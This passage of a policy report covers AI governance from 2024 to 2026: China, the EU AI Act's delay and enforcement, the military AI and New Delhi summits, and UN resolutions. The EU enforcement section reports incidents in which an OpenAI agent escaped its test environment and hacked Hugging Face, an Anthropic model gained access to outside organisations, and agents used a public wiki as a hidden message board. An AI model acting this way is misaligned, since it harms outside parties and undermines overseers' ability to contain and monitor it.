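Some Western observers think China's safety work is sincere even if its diplomacy is self-interested. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that concern about the most serious AI risks had spread from Chinese scientists to the political elite. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and called for systems of early warning and emergency response. He was speaking mainly to party officials, so he had less need to present China as cooperative abroad.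 The Chinese government also has a strong interest in preventing AI from escaping human control, since that would threaten the party's power as well as public safety.

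## The European Union: delaying and enforcing the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

On 27 July 2026 an amendment took effect that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Six days later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models and order their models withdrawn from the European market. The US government and much of European industry had pressed the EU to weaken the Act. The EU delayed the high-risk rules but kept the obligations on frontier developers, most of which are American.

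### The timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The EU changed some of the later dates through the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments it adopted in 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models | Same |
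| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over these developers; most transparency duties | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from AI generators that were already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Same |
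| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, exams, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for high-risk AI inside products.

### What model developers must do

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. By a rule of thumb for estimating training operations, a model with one billion parameters reaches that number after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the AI Office and for companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for complying with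 EU copyright law, which lets publishers opt out of having their work used for training.

The systemic-risk threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. Developers of models above it must also test them, reduce their risks and keep them secure. They have two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has reached the threshold, and must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A developer can try to show that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also apply these duties to a smaller model, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

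For the first year, the Commission could not penalize anyone who ignored these duties. In January 2026, several large developers were still slow to describe their training data in any detail, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess a systemic risk. The Commission asked independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write a code of practice that fills in the details, and published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

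The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health or rights.

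Signing the Commission's AI code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also lists Anthropic. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The large Chinese developers were not on the first list either.

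Meta had signed the similar safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but no regulator stood behind those.

### The Draghi report and the liability directive

While the experts were drafting the code, EU leaders were becoming more worried about economic decline. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness* in September 2024 at von der Leyen's request. He found that American developers had produced about 70% of the world's foundation models since 2017. Three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider held 2%. Almost 30% of the European start-ups that had reached a value of over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021.

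Draghi estimated that the EU needed an extra €750 to €800 billion of investment a year, more than 4% of its economic output. He blamed a fragmented market and a shortage of risk capital as well as regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and over 270 regulators, and cited the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold as an example of excessive caution. In September 2025 he asked the EU to pause the Act's rules for high-risk systems until it better understood their drawbacks.

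The Commission had by then already dropped one proposed AI law, a 2022 AI liability directive meant to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. A job applicant who suspected a hiring program of discrimination, for example, could have asked a court to make the supplier disclose evidence. If the supplier had broken certain rules, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the harm, which is otherwise hard to prove because few outsiders understand the software.

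In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Vance attacked European regulation in Paris on the same day. His speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, because work programmes take longer than a day to write, but the Commission already knew the new US administration's view of its rules. A separate directive makes producers liable for defective software from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.

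### Pressure from Washington and from European companies

In April 2025, before the code of practice was finished, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose it. In August, in a joint statement on trade, the EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs, and limits on chip exports, against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

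In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, also asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause or grace period. Mistral still signed the code of practice a few weeks later.

Four months after Regnier's reply, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times had reported that EU officials were discussing adjustments to the Act with the Trump administration. Five days after the proposal, Lutnick was in Brussels asking for more changes to EU digital rules in return for lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

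### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission presented its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. The Commission's main argument was that technical standards were late. A standard turns a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into something engineers can measure, and a supplier that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, each supplier has to guess what regulators will accept. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, and many governments had been slow to appoint regulators.

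The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, turned these deadlines into fixed start dates. Companies now know when the rules begin, but the rules will begin on those dates even if the standards are late again. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

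The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also made several other changes:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They have to take measures that support such knowledge.
- AI in machinery moves out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.
- Suppliers who decide that their system is not high-risk after all still have to register it, but with less information.
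- More companies may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.
- The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

The new ban on sexual images covers tools made to produce them, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after sexual images made with its Grok tool spread on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

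### Concession or simplification?

Consumer groups think the EU gave way to industry, and some critics add that it gave way to Trump. The Commission says it only made the law easier to apply, and in the regulation's preamble the EU promises not to reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer organisation BEUC said the changes weakened key protections, while the technology associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE said they missed an opportunity to simplify the rules further.

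The final text does not support the Commission's claim about protection. If a hiring program rejects someone in early 2027, that person will lack safeguards that the original Act would have provided, such as human oversight and checks on the training data. The effect can also last longer than the 16-month delay. A supplier that puts a hiring program on the market in November 2027 can usually keep selling the same design after December without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it makes a significant change. This exception was already in the Act, but the later start date means it covers more systems.

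The text of the Omnibus also gives little support to the claim that the EU gave way to Washington. American officials had complained most about the rules for online platforms and the code of practice for general-purpose models. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of model developers or raise the 10^25 threshold that Draghi had criticised, and it gave the AI Office more authority over the large American companies. The delay helps suppliers of medical devices, credit scores and recruitment software, many of them European. European industry therefore seems to have influenced the outcome more than the US government, though American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act.

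### France and Germany

France and Germany, the two largest member states, jointly asked for a 12-month postponement of the high-risk rules at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission's proposal. In 2023 they had also worked together to oppose binding duties for general-purpose models.

France and Germany differ more on how to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology. Macron wants public authorities to prefer European suppliers. German governments have usually been more cautious, because German manufacturers export heavily to the United States and could suffer from retaliation. German machine builders also lobbied for the special treatment that machinery now receives in the Omnibus. In June 2026 Germany joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, but France was not among the new members.

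### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. It describes its approach in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its experts and a developer discuss how to assess and reduce risks. If these are not enough, it can go further since 2 August 2026:

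1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer must give them access.
3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The Commission can also impose fines for false or incomplete answers and for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before it issues an order, it usually lets the developer offer commitments, which it can then make binding.

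The AI Office has few staff for this work. About 40 of its 140 employees worked on safety before the new powers began (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Omnibus calls for "adequate" resources but leaves the amount to later budgets.

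### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies worldwide and mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such a request is a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation. Cornelißen adds that the AI Office had not yet had informal contact with most of the first recipients.

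Two incidents from the summer soon became more important. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report about this. On 11 September Regnier told the providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

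*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October it called a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control. By early December it had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall.

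The incidents have exposed a legal uncertainty. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin mentions think this puts the companies' tests outside the AI Office's authority. But the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". A court could reconcile the two provisions by applying the duty only to models already on the market. The AI Office could then act against a released model but perhaps not against a more capable one that had escaped from a laboratory, a gap that Biden's reporting rule did not have.

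### The EU's position abroad

European officials have supported more international cooperation than the Trump administration wants. Tanner and colleagues report that the Commission's representative at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In September von der Leyen endorsed slowing the development of frontier AI, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed. Eight of the EU's 27 member states supported a call at the UN General Assembly to control frontier models.

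The EU joined Pax Silica in the same summer because it needs foreign chips and cloud services for nearly everything it plans to do with AI. By the UN panel's figures, all countries outside the United States and China have a combined share of only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. In the trade statement of August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. These purchases would give European developers more computing power but make them more dependent on American export policy. The United States also depends on Europe, above all for ASML's machines, but the EU has not used that dependence as openly as Trump has used chips.

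García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that the EU has the most complete rules for frontier AI but little power to make others follow them. "Rules without leverage are not governance," she writes. This somewhat understates the EU's leverage. OpenAI filed its incident report, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Access to the European market is still valuable to these companies.

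However, if the Commission used its strongest power and recalled a leading American model, European companies that had built products on it would lose it too, and they might have no European model of the same quality to replace it. They already lost access suddenly during the hold on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Cornelißen advises European software teams to list a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk and to rehearse switching to a second provider or to a model they run themselves.

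## The A Coruña and New Delhi summits, February 2026

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed the final document on the day, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Two weeks later in New Delhi, both countries endorsed a declaration on civilian AI, as did the EU and, eventually, 88 other countries.

### The military summits

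The A Coruña summit was the third in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands started the series in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley Park summit. At these summits, officials, companies and researchers discuss how armed forces should use AI, from supply planning to weapons. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so it gives European governments no common rules for them.

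| Summit | Final text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The A Coruña document was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. In the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) writes that China did not support the two earlier texts either. But RSIS, which compared all three, reports that China endorsed the first.

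The texts became more practical over time. In Seoul, governments listed 20 actions but gave little detail on how to carry them out. In A Coruña, they tried to describe what a defence ministry should do. Suppose an army wants to buy software that recommends targets. Under REAIM (2026), lawyers would review whether the system is legal, and engineers would test it for the army's intended use. Operators would train on it before using it in the field. The army would keep records so that investigators could later reconstruct a decision, and the software would support a commander's judgement without replacing it.

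The document also invites governments to share information about their policies and to consider emergency communication arrangements to prevent a malfunction from starting a war. Everything in it is voluntary. The signatories list "loss of control" among the risks of military AI and expect that rapid advances, possibly even to artificial superintelligence, may outpace methods for testing such systems.

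More countries endorsed the document after the summit. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Ukraine. The list includes 22 of the EU's 27 members, among them France, Germany and Italy, but not Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland or Slovakia.

### Why the United States and China did not sign

The best evidence of American motives is a vote four months earlier, in October 2025, when the United States opposed a UN resolution on military AI after supporting the previous one. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the US government said the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and over American soldiers. The explanation concerned the UN, but the resolution's sponsors, the Netherlands and South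 Korea, had hosted the first two REAIM summits, so the objection would apply to that summit series too.

The Pentagon had also changed its policy. Its AI strategy of January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and made lawfulness the only limit on the military's use of AI. At the 2023 summit in The Hague, the Biden administration had launched a separate political declaration on military AI, and it later set up working groups to implement it. That work stopped when Trump returned to office.

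China had objected in Seoul to a passage about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. That objection cannot fully explain why China did not sign in A Coruña, because the new document does not mention nuclear weapons. The drafters left the subject out even though an expert commission set up by the Dutch government had recommended a binding agreement on it. But they described their text as building on the Seoul document, so by signing it China would have implied some support for the passage it had rejected.

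In A Coruña the Chinese delegation supported many of the same principles. Its leader, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry, said that weapons should always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race. He also wanted the UN to play its "due role", according to the official summary in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The summary does not explain why China did not sign.

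Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, suggested reasons for both countries' positions. Jin thought China distrusted vague terms such as "responsible use", feared rules that would lock in Western dominance, and wanted freedom to catch up in military AI. Jin thought the United States wanted to protect its lead and preferred to write rules with allies. These are a journalist's interpretations, and the one about the United States is hard to reconcile with its decision to abandon the declaration it had written with its allies. The claim that China wants to catch up is more convincing because it contradicts China's official line that it is not racing anyone.

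Many smaller countries hesitated as well. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants everyone to be careful but does not want to restrict itself while its enemies go ahead. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that the more concrete policies made some governments uncomfortable. Delegates also mentioned tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries wary of signing joint texts.

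That tension might explain why the three Baltic states and Poland, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, are not on the Spanish list. But Finland and Romania are in a similar position and did sign.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that the middle powers should continue regardless of how far the United States and China take part. They note that armies are already using AI in Ukraine and elsewhere, and that smaller countries need to learn how to do so safely. This is a good argument for sharing testing methods and training, but a weaker one for rules meant to prevent an arms race, since the two countries most able to start one would be outside them. The A Coruña summit ended without a host for a fourth meeting.

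### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The UN has a separate process for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and protocols on particular weapons. The members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

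At a conference in Geneva that November, the EU members Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed negotiations on a new binding protocol, together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Nicole van Rooijen, the group's director, said only about a dozen countries opposed such an instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

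Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. The conference's members decide by consensus, so either country could block the proposal.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. The supporters first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a treaty. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the drafters had deleted the second phrase and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate". Løvold edits a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns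 for binding rules, but his account is detailed and matches the final wording. His account suggests that the United States helped weaken the proposal earlier, while Russia alone made the last demands.

On 21 November 2026, the conference gave a group of government experts two years to write the instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni is right that the experts can now draft provisions, but they must agree on them by consensus, which gives the United States and Russia the same veto in 2028.

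Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly instead, where a majority can adopt a text without consensus. Just Security had predicted before A Coruña that there would be loud calls for this if the Geneva conference fell short. A treaty made that way would bind only the countries that joined it, which probably would not include the main military powers.

### A trade fair in New Delhi

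The India AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February, resembled a trade fair as much as a diplomatic meeting. Companies announced large investments, and members of the public could attend. The Indian government also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people took a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours, according to its magazine New India Samachar (2026).

Much of the discussion was about how a country can use AI well without building everything itself. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that India, for instance, concentrated on public services in its 22 languages. Several panellists recommended that other countries also focus on particular national needs, because few can afford to train the largest models.

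The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Each one comes with at least one voluntary initiative:

| Pillar | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on wider access to the basic resources for AI |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
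| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. The signatories "take note" of most of the initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising support. The charter on access, for example, does not oblige rich countries to provide any chips. A government that signed could ignore all seven initiatives without violating any commitment it made in the text.

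### How many countries signed

Published counts of the endorsements range from 86 to 92, mainly because more governments signed after the summit. On 21 February the Indian minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced endorsements from 86 countries and two organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes this figure under a headline that wrongly gives the total as 88 countries. A few days later Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU.

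The foreign ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. New India Samachar's March count of 91 endorsers probably consists of the 89 countries and both organisations. If so, the counts are consistent, and the only real change is the rise from 86 countries to 90.

The list includes governments that agree on very little else, such as Iran and Israel, or Russia and Ukraine. Britain, which like the United States had refused to sign in Paris, also endorsed the text. All 27 EU members did too, including the five missing from the A Coruña list. Argentina, South Africa and Turkey are the only G20 countries that did not endorse it.

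### Kratsios's speech

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation, which included senior officials from the State and Commerce departments. Kratsios (2026) presented his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, as a continuation of Vance's in Paris. He welcomed the change in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's dialogue on AI, still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

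Kratsios made three arguments against global governance. He thought rules should meet the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He warned that governments could use safety as an excuse for central control, which would make tyranny more likely. He also said a focus on speculative risks protects the companies already in the lead and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he saw as a source of abundance that fear had held back for decades.

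He supported rules for particular sectors and uses of AI in the United States, and he said that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. His position is more coherent than the phrase "totally reject" suggests, but it still does not address dangers that cross borders.

Kratsios used the second half of the speech to sell American AI. He told the other governments that they could achieve AI sovereignty by adopting the best available technology now, while their own companies caught up. He said that American firms would build data centres in their countries: "They build it; it's yours." He promised open models that users could adapt to local languages, without "embedded political orthodoxies", an obvious reference to Chinese censorship. He also announced financing and volunteers under the American AI Exports Program, and an initiative to develop standards for AI agents.

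The offer had attractions for poorer countries, since Kratsios correctly identified two of their main obstacles, a lack of money and a lack of engineers, and offered some help with both. The promise of ownership is true of a data centre or a downloaded open-weight model, but not of a closed model in an American company's cloud, as the hold on Anthropic's models showed in June.

### Why the United States signed after refusing in Paris

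The two declarations differ most on the points that American officials had reportedly disliked in 2025.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International governance | Better coordination | No mention; voluntary cooperation that respects national sovereignty |
| Safety | AI should be "safe" and "ethical" | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" is in the title | The word does not appear; access to AI for all countries |
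| Environment | AI should be environmentally sustainable | AI should be energy-efficient |
| Market power | Avoid concentration in a few companies | No mention |

In New Delhi the signatories also supported "industry-led voluntary measures" for security, which is close to the Trump administration's policy. Data-centre companies want energy efficiency because it lowers their costs, whereas sustainability might imply limits on building. The United States could therefore sign without changing its position. The text no longer mentioned market power, which suited the United States too, because most of the companies that might dominate the market are American.

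India's aims may still have mattered more than American objections. The Indian government wanted as many signatures as possible, and the text was mild enough to be acceptable to China, Russia and Iran too. The United States also had a commercial reason to be polite, since it would have been awkward to reject the Indian government's declaration in the same week as courting Indian customers. Kratsios told the summit that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, and he criticised Biden for putting India in a second tier of chip buyers.

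Britain's signature is harder to explain by the wording. The British government had found the Paris text too vague on global governance and national security. In New Delhi the signatories did not mention global governance, and they agreed only that security is important. Either the government had lowered its standards or the reasons it gave in 2025 were incomplete.

### China and the EU in New Delhi

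China endorsed the declaration but had little presence at the summit, probably partly because the Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the event. The Chinese government may also have seen little point in promoting a rival host's summit, because its own conference in Shanghai was five months away and its plans for WAICO were well advanced. Much of the declaration fits Chinese policy, including the passages on open-source AI, access for poorer countries and national sovereignty.

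The EU was also less prominent than it had been in Paris. Its governments saw the text in advance. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft in which the number of countries is still blank and the opening is almost word for word the same as in the final version. The EU thus accepted a text that, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, does not mention human rights. This had little legal effect on the EU, because the declaration lets each government choose "appropriate policy frameworks", and the AI Act is one. But the EU gave up a chance to get its own principles into a text that the United States and China would both sign.

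### Safety and the poorer countries

Critics said the New Delhi summit had pushed safety aside, and the wording of its declaration supports them. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", and it does not mention frontier models, the subject for which Britain had founded the summit series. Its section on secure and trusted AI deals with security and trust in general terms, and the signatories say only that "deepening our understanding" of security remains important. Two weeks earlier, the governments that signed in A Coruña had warned about loss of control, even though their subject was narrower.

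Supporters of the summit saw the change of subject as overdue. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, thought it good for the world to stop viewing AI only as a race between the United States and China. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* reports that he credited India with rejecting that view most confidently. For a country without enough electricity, computers or teachers, a lack of AI can be a more immediate problem than a dangerous frontier model.

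Development belongs on the agenda alongside safety. Poorer countries are also exposed to cyberattacks and faulty systems, and most of them have no institute that could test a model before a hospital uses it. A shared testing service would have served both development and safety. The declaration's collection of tools and benchmarks is a small step in that direction, if someone maintains it.

It is also doubtful how much poorer countries as a group shaped the agenda. India set it as host, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are listed as endorsing the declaration, and Nigeria, the continent's most populous, is not among them. The declaration itself contained no promise of money or computing power for the countries that signed it. The firmest offers in New Delhi came from companies and the US government, which set their own terms.

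The governments meeting in A Coruña specified what armies should do, and neither the United States nor China endorsed their text. India secured both countries' endorsement in New Delhi by asking for almost no commitments. The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit in Geneva will have to decide how specific a text they want. The summit's theme, innovation and trust, leaves room for safety to return to the agenda.

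## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI, 2024 to 2026

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States led the first, in March, on safe AI. China led the second, in July, on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need for AI. But in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, while China and America's European allies voted in favor.

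### The two resolutions of 2024

Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that more than 120 other countries backed the American text. The US representative told the Assembly that governments had to "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

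The American resolution in the UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), is mostly about making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". It encourages developers to test systems and reduce their risks before release. It also supports fault reporting by users and outside experts, and labels for AI-generated content. Its strongest passage calls on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

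China's resolution had over 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), encourages richer countries to share knowledge, train staff and set up joint laboratories. It gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation. It also refers to human rights and the risks of AI, but does not ask anyone to test a system before releasing it.

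Suppose a poor country wants software that decides who receives welfare payments. The American text would mainly call for the government to test the software for bias, explain its decisions and let people challenge them. The Chinese text would mainly call for the country to have the engineers and computers it needs to run the software.

The Chinese text also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI and expresses concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder its development. It names no country, but Chinese diplomats probably had American chip controls in mind, since their government had criticised "unilateral coercive measures" in 2023.

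The two texts still have a lot in common. Both cover only civilian AI, and neither is legally binding. The American resolution even puts the digital divide first, with governments resolving to bridge it in the opening operative paragraph. Developing countries are in the majority, so any sponsor has to offer them something.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024. In it, they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details, which lasted until August 2025 and resulted in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

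| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Rhythm | One report a year, plus shorter briefs | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
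| Result | A "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report | A summary by the two co-chairs |

The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can have the same nationality or employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN staff cannot serve.

The panel has no power to test models or demand information from companies, so it depends on what researchers and developers publish. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI. The Assembly gave the two bodies no new budget. It asked UN staff to support them with existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to make donations, which must be public.

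The United States let the resolution pass by consensus, although Trump had been in office for seven months and American diplomats could have demanded a vote and opposed it. They did so at the same meeting with an unrelated text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, casting the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

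### The American rejection

The Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025. Kratsios told members that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. He also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

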